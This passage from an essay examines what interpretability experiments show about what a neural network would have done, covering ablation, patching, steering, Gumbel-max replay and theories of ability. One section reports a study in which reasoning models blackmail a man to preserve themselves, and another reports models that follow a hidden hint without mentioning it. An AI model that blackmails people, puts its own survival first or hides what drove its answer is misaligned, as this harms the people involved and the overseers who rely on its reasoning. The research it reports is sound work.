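It is also risky to infer from an unsuccessful patch that the output could not have been different. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, because either rock would have been enough. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a simple counterfactual test implies that neither throw caused the breakage.

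We can give the example network a third hidden unit, h3, which always has the same value as h2 and is added to B's logit. In another version, h2 and h3 together can add at most 2 to B's logit, so zB = h1 + min(2, h2 + h3). On the input (1, 2), ablating units to 0 gives the following logits.

| Units set to 0 | zA, zB without the limit | zA, zB with the limit | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 5 | 2, 3 | B |
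| h2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | B |
| h3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | B |
| h2 and h3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | A |

Without the limit, removing one unit leaves the output unchanged but cuts B's lead from 3 to 1, so a researcher who measures logits will see the effect. With the limit, removing one unit doesn't change the logits either. A researcher who removed only one unit at a time would then conclude that neither contributes to the output, although together they are the only reason the network outputs B.

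Testing every combination would solve the problem, but n units have 2ⁿ combinations. Mueller recommends also activating components in runs where they are normally inactive. This works here on (1, 0), where h2 and h3 are both 0. Setting either unit to 2 raises B's logit to 3 and produces B, with or without the limit.

A related difficulty is *preemption*, in which one cause prevents another from having its effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but Suzy's hits first and breaks it, so Billy's does not. Researchers have found that some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, take over when another head stops working. Mueller expects ablation to find the main component and miss its backup. But if the backup compensates completely, ablating the main component will not change the output, so ablation will miss that component too.

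It is unclear how often full overdetermination occurs in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, as in the version without the limit. But researchers often keep only components whose individual effects exceed some threshold, so they may discard several partial causes that together have a large effect.

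### Counterfactuals that do not chain

Even if an early unit affects a later one, and the later one affects the answer, the answer might have been the same had the early unit been different. This is because counterfactual dependence is not *transitive*, as another of Hall's examples shows. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. If the boulder had not rolled, she would not have ducked. If she had not ducked, with the boulder on its way, she would have died. But if the boulder had not rolled, she would still have lived.

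The same thing happens in the example network if an earlier unit, g, adds its value to both inputs. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) when g is 0 and (2, 1) when g is 1. Raising g from 0 to 1 raises h1 from 1 to 2, but A's lead stays at 1 because g also raises h2. If h1 rose to 2 while h2 stayed at 0, A's lead would increase to 2.

Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together make the inference safe: the early variable can produce every value of the intermediate one, and the intermediate one lies on every path to the outcome. In the network with g, h1 fails the second condition because g also acts through h2. Mueller thinks single neurons will rarely meet both conditions, since information can travel between layers by a vast number of routes. A layer's complete output is more likely to meet them, but it is much harder to interpret than a single neuron.

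Tests that measure only the final answer can leave gaps in an explanation. Samuel Marks and colleagues examined why Pythia 70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters, predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. They found one mechanism that copies earlier elements of a list and another that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism seemed to start at an attention feature (a pattern of activation with an interpretable role) in layer 3, with no earlier features leading to it. Mueller repeated the analysis in 2024, but measured effects on this feature instead of on the final logits. He found features that detect particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in any order in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. A parallel chain of features tracked the commas in lists of numbers.

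The reanalysis explains how the succession feature arises, but it does not show that Pythia would have failed to predict "4" if one of the number detectors had been inactive. That would require a separate test of the output. Mueller calls the case an anecdote and notes a drawback of the approach, which is that it also picked up features that respond to numbers inside citations. These may reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts.

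### States that no input produces

If we allow any non-negative inputs, every pair of hidden values in the example network comes from some input, so patching never creates a new hidden state. This is unusual. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching single units is guaranteed to stay within the natural states only if every combination of individually possible values is possible. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r around zero. Then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but taking one value from each can give (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre.

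Such a state can activate parts of a network that are otherwise inactive. Suppose the example network receives only the four inputs in its table, and we add a unit q = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3) to B's logit. On those inputs h1 + h2 is never more than 3, so q is always 0 and the network behaves exactly as before. If we now copy h2 = 2 from the run on (1, 2) into the run on (2, 1), both hidden units are 2, which happens on none of the four inputs, and q becomes 1. The logits are 4 and 5, so the network outputs B, whereas without q they would have tied. The network would indeed have output B on (2, 1) if h2 had been 2, but only because of a unit that has no effect in any ordinary run.

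Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway*, and they built a similar circuit in which adding the average difference between two classes flips the classification. They also measured how far three common methods move the activations of language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The first adds an average difference between two conditions, the second replaces activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild them from a few interpretable features), and the third swaps a learned direction between runs. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

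Some of this divergence is avoidable. On an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained the direction-swapping method both to produce the right output and to stay near natural activations. The distance from natural activations along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still produced the intended output more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers warn that a shorter distance makes hidden pathways less likely but cannot rule them out.

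*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations at every position. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that a steered state almost surely matches no state that a prompt could produce. There are only countably many prompts, and each gives one point in a continuous space of activations, so the states that prompts produce have gaps between them. The paper proves that, for randomly initialised models trained in the usual way, steering has zero probability of landing exactly on another of these points.

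This standard is very strict, since even a nudge too small to affect any output would almost surely miss every natural point. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states can come to natural ones in general, but their experiments suggest that the gap is often substantial. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary, one position at a time. On three small models, it recovered the prompts from natural activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token of every prompt. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and running the resulting prompt without steering produced ordinary behaviour.

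Unnatural states can also produce unnatural outputs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studies questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", for which the natural activations lie near a curved surface. Steering in a straight line takes the activations off this surface. When this was done, probability jumped between concepts that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the path unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single relevant answer. Steering along the surface gave outputs much more like those of the unaltered model.

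### Can an unnatural state still reveal a cause?

Every patch that changes an activation but not the input creates a combination of the two that cannot occur in an ordinary run, such as h2 = 2 with x2 = 0. This alone doesn't discredit an experiment, because testing what a single component does requires such combinations. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a device that moves a muscle by external stimulation. The stimulation can show which muscle moves the finger without showing that the person could have moved it herself.

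It is hard to tell when an unnatural state reveals a cause that also operates in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a case where it does not. Their toy network has three hidden units, H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x, and its output is 2·H2 + H3. The network copies its input through H3, since H1 does not affect the output and H2 is always 0. On the inputs 1 and 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

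Now suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from the run on 5, but only along the direction that combines H1 and H2 equally. H1 differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference between the two units, adding 2 to each. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. A researcher who looked only at the output would think that H1 and H2 carry the number, though in ordinary runs H3 alone determines the output.

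Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They regard such effects as facts about how the network's representations are arranged, which a good method should find. They also show that the proposed test for illusions is too strict. The test keeps only the part of a direction that the output depends on and checks whether the effect remains. Applying it to H3, the true carrier, reduces the output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject H3.

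Wu and colleagues are right that the effect is real, since the weights turn an active H2 into a higher output, but this does not make H2 part of how the network copies numbers. Reachability also does not distinguish the good patch from the bad one. Copying H3 alone gives the state (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, because H1 and H3 are always equal in ordinary runs. The mismatch is harmless because the output does not depend on H1. The natural state (5, 0, 5) gives the same output by the same route, so what we learn from the patch also applies to ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues similarly count a divergence as harmless when it does not affect later computations, provided that the claim under test is not about the part that diverged.

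We can catch many misleading patches by comparing the effect of patching part of a state with the effect of copying the whole state. If we copy H1 and H2 in full, the state is (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, so these two units normally pass nothing on. Tanyel and Ayvaz make this comparison in language models. They use the effect of copying a component's whole state as the reference because this transfers what the network actually computed there and involves no training. To a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way.

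Across six small models, replacing only a learned direction in the network's state moved the output significantly further than replacing the whole state did at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one model, replacing the whole state at the verb of a film review moved the predicted verdict 9 per cent as far as switching to the opposite review did, while replacing only the learned direction moved it 86 per cent as far. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the whole-state effect instead of rewarding larger changes, so it came largely from the training objective. Replacing the whole state is not a perfectly natural comparison either, since copying the state at some positions and not others mixes two runs. In one model, copying the state at two words changed the output about 20 per cent more than changing the whole input did.

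Even if a steered state is unreachable, the model may be able to produce the same output another way. Mishra and colleagues tested this by placing up to 64 worked examples before a request. With 32 or more, Llama-3.2-1B often responded much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. An ordinary prompt could therefore produce the behaviour through different internal states.

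## What would the network have said with the same random draw?

Most of the experiments above measured logits or greedy outputs, which involve no chance. If the program samples, it is easy to confuse how likely an output would be after a change to the network with what a particular run would have produced. Suppose the example network receives (1, 0), the program samples A, and we ask what the output would have been if h2 had been 1 instead of 0. Both logits would have been 2, so if we make the change and sample again, we get A with probability 0.5. This is an *interventional* claim, because it describes what the altered network tends to do. To find out what *this* run would have produced, we also have to keep its random draw. The fact that the run produced A tells us something about that draw, so 0.5 may no longer be the right probability.

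*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) argues that research on language models often blurs this difference. The paper follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes claims about which things occur together, what happens when we change something, and what would have happened in a past case. Copying an activation from one run into another and then sampling afresh supports only a claim about what happens when we change something.

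*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with a model that answers that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and continue with new draws, the text may go on to thank the user for asking. With the original draws, it might instead describe purple as the colour of lavender. Reusing the seed alone would not restore these draws, because the edited words are now part of the input and the generator would use its first number for the first token after the edit, where the original answer used a later one.

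### One noise value for each token

Both papers solve the problem with the *Gumbel-max* method, which samples from the same probabilities as softmax in a different way. The program draws a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit, and outputs the token with the largest total:

output = the token i with the largest z_i + g_i

We can sample each g_i from the Gumbel distribution by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). Each token then wins with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is in the noise values, so once we fix them, the logits determine the output.

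If the program stored the noise, we can change the network or the prompt, add the same noise values to the new logits, and see which token has the highest total. If it didn't, we can infer which noise values are compatible with the observed token. For the example network on (1, 0), Ravfogel and colleagues' procedure first draws a total for the winner, A, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln(e² + e¹), or about 2.31. It then draws a total for B from a Gumbel distribution shifted by B's logit, allowing only values below A's total. Suppose the totals are 2.9 for A and 2.2 for B. Subtracting the original logits of 2 and 1 leaves noise values of 0.9 for A and 1.2 for B. With h2 set to 1, the totals become 2.9 and 3.2, so this run would have output B. If B's original total had been 1.5, its noise would have been 0.5, and A would still have won by 2.9 to 2.5.

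Only the difference between the two noise values matters here, so we can list every case.

| gA − gB | Probability | Output with h2 = 0 | Output with h2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 0.500 | A | A |
| between −1 and 0 | 0.231 | A | B |
| below −1 | 0.269 | B | B |

Since the original run output A, we can rule out the last row. The first two rows have a combined probability of 0.731, and the output stays A after the change only in the first, which has probability 0.5. The probability that this run would still have output A is therefore 0.5/0.731 = 0.684.

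### The answer depends on the sampler

The figure of 0.684 depends on the sampler as well as the token probabilities. A has a probability of 0.731 before the change and 0.5 after it. These add up to 1.231, so at least 0.231 of the possible draws must give A both times, and at most 0.5 of them can. Dividing by 0.731 gives a range from 0.316 to 0.684, and each value in that range is produced by some sampler.

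The sampler described by Hydari and Iqbal, which lays the probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, agrees with the Gumbel-max method in this case. If A always comes first, it covers the interval from 0 to 0.731 before the change and from 0 to 0.5 after it. A run with a draw of 0.42 would have output A again, but one with a draw of 0.6 would have switched to B. Of the runs that originally output A, 0.5/0.731, or about 68%, would still have output A.

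Now suppose the sampler puts the more probable token first and breaks ties in favour of B. Before the change, A again covers draws up to 0.731. After it, B comes first and A covers draws from 0.5 to 1. Only draws between 0.5 and 0.731 give A both times, so the probability that A would still have been chosen falls to 0.316. The effect is greater if we set h2 to 2, which reduces A's probability to 0.269. The probability that A would still have been chosen is then 0.368 under the Gumbel-max method and zero under the sorting sampler, although a fresh run gives A 26.9 per cent of the time with either method.

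Both papers prefer Gumbel-max because it has a property called *counterfactual stability*. Roughly, a different token should replace the original one only if the change multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the original's. With two tokens, this property determines the answer. Raising h2 makes B more likely, so no run that output B can switch to A. Every run that outputs A after the change must therefore have output A before it, which gives 0.684 again.

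With three tokens, the order of the stretches starts to matter. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and we lower A's logit until they are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If the stretches run in the order A, B, C, then B moves from 0.4–0.7 to 0.1–0.55. Half the draws that gave B now give C, even though B and C gained equal probability. With the order B, C, A, every draw that gave B still gives B. The Gumbel-max method also always keeps B, because B's total is still higher than C's and A's has only fallen.

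When there are more than two tokens, other samplers besides Gumbel-max also satisfy stability. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore add an assumption from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled a judgement as a contest between options, each with a fixed strength plus random noise. If the noise for each option is independent and comes from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces softmax for three or more options. They justify the assumption by precedent, and it is hard to see what else could support it. A language model's sampler is code, so we can inspect it, unlike the source of the noise in a person's judgement. If a server's sampler sorts the tokens, what it would have output depends on the sorting, even if another method seems more natural.

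### Replaying the noise in real models

Chatzi and colleagues built the Gumbel-max sampler into two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and stored the state of the random number generator at each step. Their counterfactuals are therefore literally true of the programs they ran. In one test, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure that vanishes at her touch. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random draws, the story diverged after a few words. With the original draws, the next sentence and the opening of the one after it stayed the same. Then the plot changed, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words.

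They also collected answers to 2,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. They edited each answer in two separate ways, replacing one random token in the first half or one in the second half. Across the 4,000 edits, continuations with the old noise were closer to the original text than continuations with new noise, for both models and at every setting. When they repeated the comparison on Llama with the interval sampler, the old draws again kept the text closer to the original than new draws did, but not as close as with Gumbel-max.

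The same method can test for bias. The researchers asked each model for census records of fictional people and got 114 usable records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed a person's sex and regenerated what followed with the same noise. Most of Llama's men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of its women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. The original records did not show this, because men and women had the same median income. Fresh draws would also have shown an average effect, but the claim about individuals needs replay. The share of people whose income would have stayed the same can vary with the sampler, just as the survival of A does.

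Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to look for side effects of editing a model. They had a model continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, inferred noise that would have produced each continuation, and replayed that noise in an altered version of the model. An alteration that didn't affect these sentences would leave them unchanged, so any difference comes from the alteration and not from new random draws. The alterations included steering, further training to follow instructions, and MEMIT, a method that rewrites a single fact by changing some of the weights. In one sentence, the instruction training changed an Egyptian weightlifter to a squash player. The MEMIT edits, which placed the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand, changed the text least, with an edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent. The sentences were unrelated to either fact, so even these edits affected more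 than their targets.

They then replayed 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris. With the edited model, 54.6 per cent placed it in Rome and 45.4 per cent still placed it in Paris. The second figure is likely higher than the edited model's general rate of saying "Paris". The team selected sentences in which the original model had said that word, so the inferred noise tends to favour it. The original sentences came from an ordinary sampling routine, so the results describe those runs only if that routine uses its random numbers as Gumbel-max does.

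Noise can also be inferred for a text that no model wrote. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer noise under which a language model would have produced a student's essay, then generate a revision using the same noise and a prompt for a higher mark. They multiply the noise by an adjustable factor to control how closely the revision follows the original. On one set of student essays, their revisions were closer to the originals and better matched to the requested mark than those of three other methods. The method is useful for teaching, but it doesn't show what the student would have written, because the student didn't write the essay by sampling with Gumbel noise.

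### When the same token means a different action

Suppose a language model playing a text adventure chooses between numbered actions. It meets a bear in the woods and outputs "2", which means hiding. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where "2" means facing the animal and the other two options are cautious. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that replaying token noise can give misleading answers about agents. Having observed "2", we infer noise that favours "2", so we would consider the model more likely to face the lion than if we used a fresh draw, even though the choice we observed was cautious.

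They propose replaying the meaning of the action instead of the token. A researcher chooses an *abstraction*, Y, that describes what an action means in its context, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. The method infers noise for Y from the observed action, works out how likely each value of Y is in the new situation, and then picks an action that fits. Suppose that in the jungle a fresh draw gives options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that the inference gives caution a probability of 0.8. The method divides this 0.8 between the two cautious options, 1 and 3, in proportion to their original probabilities, so they get 0.48 and 0.32. Option 2, facing the lion, gets the remaining 0.2.

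The researchers compared the two methods on 250 short biographies written by GPT2-XL, an older model. They steered the model by shifting its activations from those typical of men's biographies towards those typical of women's. The most likely profession then differed from the original in 40 per cent of cases with token noise and 4 per cent with profession as the abstraction. In a second test, they replaced the last token of Reddit comments and compared the emotion expressed in the model's continuations. The emotion changed in 32 per cent of cases with token noise and 2 per cent with the abstract method. When another language model chose the abstraction, the figures were 54 and 27 per cent.

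These results show that the method preserves what it is designed to preserve, but they don't settle what the model would have done. The program's random numbers select tokens, and none is drawn separately for caution. If we reran the program in the jungle with its actual noise and it output "2", then "It would have faced the lion" would be true of that program. Pona and colleagues' answer is about an agent whose caution carries over from one situation to the other. The two answers don't contradict each other, because they hold different things fixed, but the second depends on the researcher's choice of abstraction. If we coded actions by whether the character stays put, hiding from the bear and facing the lion could both count as staying, and the abstract method would favour facing the lion too.

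Another weakness of token replay, which appears in any long text, is that it matches draws by position. If the new version of a sentence is one token longer, the noise that selected a word now applies to its neighbour, so keeping "the same draw" no longer preserves anything a reader would recognise.

### Where a text could have gone differently

Other researchers let the random draw vary and ask at which points a text was likely to go differently. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took a response from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and, at each position, tried every alternative token with a high enough probability. They let the model finish the response many times and recorded the final answers, weighted by each path's probability. They call a token a *forking token* if the distribution of final answers changes abruptly at its position.

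In one question about an actress, continuations from each of the first 33 tokens most often ended in the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At the 34th, the distribution collapsed onto the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The original answer came from greedy decoding, so the most probable token at that point led away from the most frequent final answer. Some forks are unsurprising, such as the year in "The current year is 2021", which determines whether the British head of state is Queen Elizabeth or King Charles. Others occurred at punctuation marks and spaces. Forking tokens appeared in many of the analysed answers, across seven tasks.

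Models that reason at length before answering are harder to study in this way, because they may repeat an idea after a researcher removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought (the text a model writes before its answer) that ended in blackmail, and regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence. If a removed idea reappeared, they resampled until it did not. They call the number of attempts this took the idea's *resilience*.

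Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. When the researchers removed a sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important, much as a backup component can hide the effect of an ablation. The experiment tested only sentences, so a model could stop writing about its survival while the same consideration still influenced its activations.

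Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Handwritten sentences had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning, obtained by repeatedly sampling from the model at that point, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. If we want to know where the text could have gone, these are the right sentences to test, because the model might actually have written them there. Their larger effect does not by itself make the result more accurate.

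A text need not have a single turning point. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of each, the first two, and so on into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small steps, and no single step was the point at which the model could still have answered correctly.

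### A chance or a choice?

Resampling shows that another text had a certain probability given the text so far. That makes the other text agentially possible if the agential state leaves out the sampling noise, but List denies that the outcomes of a random process are options an agent can choose between. The reason is clear in a network, whose contribution ends with the logits. Two runs on (1, 0) that end in A and B have the same weights, input, activations and logits, and differ only in random numbers generated independently of all of these. In the debate on human free will, this is the problem of luck. If two people have exactly the same thoughts up to the moment of decision and then decide differently, nobody seems to have brought about the difference.

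With the bear and the lion, noise that favours option 2 favours it whether "2" means hiding or fighting. Somebody who hides because it is safer would pick a different number if the labels changed. Only the network's logits, not the draw, can respond to such a change. So if a sampled output reflects reasons for one action over another, it does so through the probabilities. The draw only determines which of the actions occurs this time.

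When psychologists and economists apply Thurstone's model to people, the noise usually represents influences that the researcher hasn't measured, such as a passing mood or a detail the person noticed. Many of these influences belong to the person and may even be reasons. The noise in a language model doesn't represent anything of this kind. This difference is a reply to the objection that Thurstone's model has the same form and that these researchers credit people with choices.

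The case for a choice is slightly stronger over a long text, because the network processes each sampled token and can respond to it. When Macar and colleagues removed a plan and it came back several sentences later, the network's computations had led different draws to the same result. This looks more like agency than a single draw does. But it also weakens the case that random draws give the network alternatives, since the more reliably a plan returns, the less often resampling leads to a different result. Forks are most common where the network's own computation doesn't settle the outcome. If a network has options in the sense that matters for agents, they don't come from the random draw, and the network would still have them under greedy decoding.

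## When is a network able to give an answer that it did not give?

A pupil who knows long division but gets a sum wrong could have got it right. We mean that she had the ability and failed to use it, not that a random draw might have put another digit on the page. People often mean that a language model had an unused ability when they say it could have answered correctly. To assess the claim, we need to know what an ability is and how to tell that a model has one it isn't using.

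The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of ability. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the *specific* ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the *general* ability. The difference matters for blame. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, repeats an example in which Ben, an excellent swimmer, watches a child drown while he is tied to a chair. Ben is able to swim, but we can't blame him for not saving the child, because he wasn't able to swim there and then.

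The example network outputs B on (1, 2), so it has the general ability to output B. On (1, 0) with greedy decoding, it lacks the specific ability to do so, and inferring the specific ability from the general one is the same mistake as blaming Ben. Being able to output B also differs from being able to answer correctly. If the task is to name the larger input, the right answer on (1, 0) is A, and outputting B would have been an error.

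General abilities of this kind are properties of the network's weights, so two copies that receive different inputs have the same general abilities. As we saw, what is agentially possible for the two copies can still differ.

### Would she succeed if she tried?

The best-known theory of ability is the *conditional analysis*. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that a person can do something if she would do it were she to choose to. Later versions replaced "choose" with "try", partly because people do many things without first choosing to do them:

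S is able to do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to do X.

This fits easily with determinism. Even if the past made it certain that someone would not try, it can still be true that she would have succeeded if she had tried.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Keith Lehrer raised an objection to the conditional analysis that many took to be fatal. In the example, Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets and cannot bring himself to try to take one from a bowl. There is nothing wrong with his hand, so he would succeed if he tried, and the conditional analysis therefore implies that he is able to take one. But he can only take one by trying to, and he is unable to try.

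List rejects the analysis for this reason and adds a logical argument adapted from Lehrer. Suppose an agent does not try to do X, and that if she does not try, she cannot do X. It follows that she cannot do X, but this leaves open whether she would do X if she tried. So "she can do X" and "she would do X if she tried" cannot mean the same thing.

A newer theory defines abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. On this view, an agent is able to do X if she has a disposition to do X when she tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that the theory has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis. List objects with the example of a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She keeps her disposition throughout but can do little to play better at that moment, so a disposition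 is not enough for a specific ability. The objection is weaker against the theory as an account of general ability, since most of us would agree that she is still able to play the sonata.

### What is the chance that she can?

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the conditional approach with evidence from judgments of probability. In his example, five-year-old Susie hits the bullseye with about one dart in a thousand. Mandelkern puts the chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock at 0.1 per cent, which matches his informal polling. If "able" meant only that a hit is compatible with her body and her surroundings, the chance should be close to 100 per cent. If "able" meant that she has control over hitting the bullseye, the chance should be zero.

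People might be reporting the chance that she *will* hit a bullseye. To rule this out, Mandelkern supposes that there is only a 50 per cent chance that she throws. The chance that she hits a bullseye then falls to 0.05 per cent, but the chance that she is able to hit one intuitively stays at 0.1 per cent. This is the probability that she succeeds given that she tries, as the conditional analysis predicts.

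These judgments fit poorly with List's reading of "can", on which someone can do anything that is agentially possible for them. Hitting a bullseye is presumably consistent with every psychological fact about Susie, so on his reading it should be nearly certain that she can hit one. Also requiring that she would succeed if she tried, a restriction List credits to Storrs-Fox, would give the right probability, but it reintroduces the conditional. The evidence is also limited to a few people's intuitions about English sentences and some checks in Hindi and French.

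Mandelkern thinks the simple analysis is wrong as it stands. In one of his examples, someone has crossed the wires in a lift, so that the button for the second floor leads to the third and the button for the third leads to the second. Susie can get to the second floor, but not by trying to. He favours a version on which an agent is able to do X if there is *some* available action such that, if she tried to do it, she would do X. Taking a red sweet is plausibly not available to Larry, so this version also seems to give the right result in his case. But "available" looks very much like "able to try", which is close to what we wanted to explain. Kittle also argues that Lehrer's objection still applies to the revised analysis.

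Two of Mandelkern's other cases are useful for thinking about machines. In the first, if a lift has a 70 per cent chance of holding when somebody loads it with 3,000 pounds, there is a 70 per cent chance that it is able to carry that weight. The lift doesn't try anything, so whoever loads it must be the one trying. In the second, Jim faces ten buttons and doesn't know which one turns on the autopilot. The chance that he can turn it on is 10 per cent if we treat pressing some button as a single option, but 100 per cent if we count each button as a separate option, because one of them is certain to work. A user who doesn't know which prompt will bring out the right answer is in the same position as Jim.

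### What takes the place of trying in a network?

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They analyse general abilities and don't assume that a model is an agent. Their definition requires three preliminary choices.

An evaluator first decides what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and weights, which together define a function from a list of tokens to logits. Everything else belongs to the *background conditions*: how software splits text into tokens, the temperature, the sampling method, the wording around a question, and any filter that blocks certain outputs. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and they think it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model if every evaluation holds it fixed.

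The evaluator then chooses a set of *queries* and a standard of success for each. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and success means outputting 57. The same query can be written as different inputs, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

Instead of asking whether the model tried, Harding and Sharadin ask whether its output is *best explained by its being directed at* the task. With that in place, they define ability as follows:

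A model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which, across queries, it reliably succeeds in doing X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X.

They propose a behavioural test for the "if" part. An output is directed at a task if it changes when we alter the query in a relevant way and stays the same when we alter only irrelevant features of the input. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, but not when we replace the plus sign with the word "plus". Suppose a user adds an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is. The model outputs 57, which happens to be correct, but it would also output 57 for 24 + 34. Repeating the requested number explains this output better than addition does. An output can also be directed at a task and still be wrong.

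The definition leads to an evaluation procedure:

1. Fix the task and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run the model on every query under each set.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to discard outputs that were not directed at the task.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds in the outputs that remain. If there is no such set, it lacks the ability.

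Suppose we ask a model 100 sums. Under one prompt it changes the subject 60 times and gets 38 of the other 40 right. Under a second prompt it attempts 98 and gets 93 right. Its raw scores are 38 and 93 per cent, but both times it gets about 95 per cent of the sums it attempts right. The second prompt made the model attempt more sums but didn't make its attempts more accurate. Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples in a prompt often have this effect, whereas asking a model to reason step by step improves the attempts themselves. They also warn against drawing conclusions when few outputs remain after the fourth step. A model that attempted only two sums and got both right would have a perfect score, but we would have learned very little about its ability.

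### How reliable is reliable enough?

Harding and Sharadin argue that one success does not show that a model has an ability. They imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random from the vocabulary. It could produce any text that a language model produces, including a correct proof, yet almost no claim about its abilities is worth making. They do not set a threshold for reliability, because the right threshold depends on what is at stake. For a harmful ability such as writing hate speech, a single occurrence may be enough to worry us.

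*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets explicit thresholds on the probability that a model solves a task within a limit on computation. A task counts as out of reach if this probability is below a tiny bound, ε, and as within the model's capability if it is at least some chosen level, δ. Results vary most on tasks in between. The bound ε cannot be zero because softmax gives every token some probability.

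When the example network samples, it names the larger input with a probability of 0.731 on (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), so it is able to do the task if the threshold δ is 0.7 but not if δ is 0.9. With greedy decoding, it is always right. Harding and Sharadin count the decoding method as a background condition and require only one favourable set of conditions, so on their account the network has the ability whichever threshold we choose.

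The number of attempts matters as much as the threshold. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will almost always fail a user who asks once. If somebody samples 500 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 per cent, but they need a way to recognise a correct answer.

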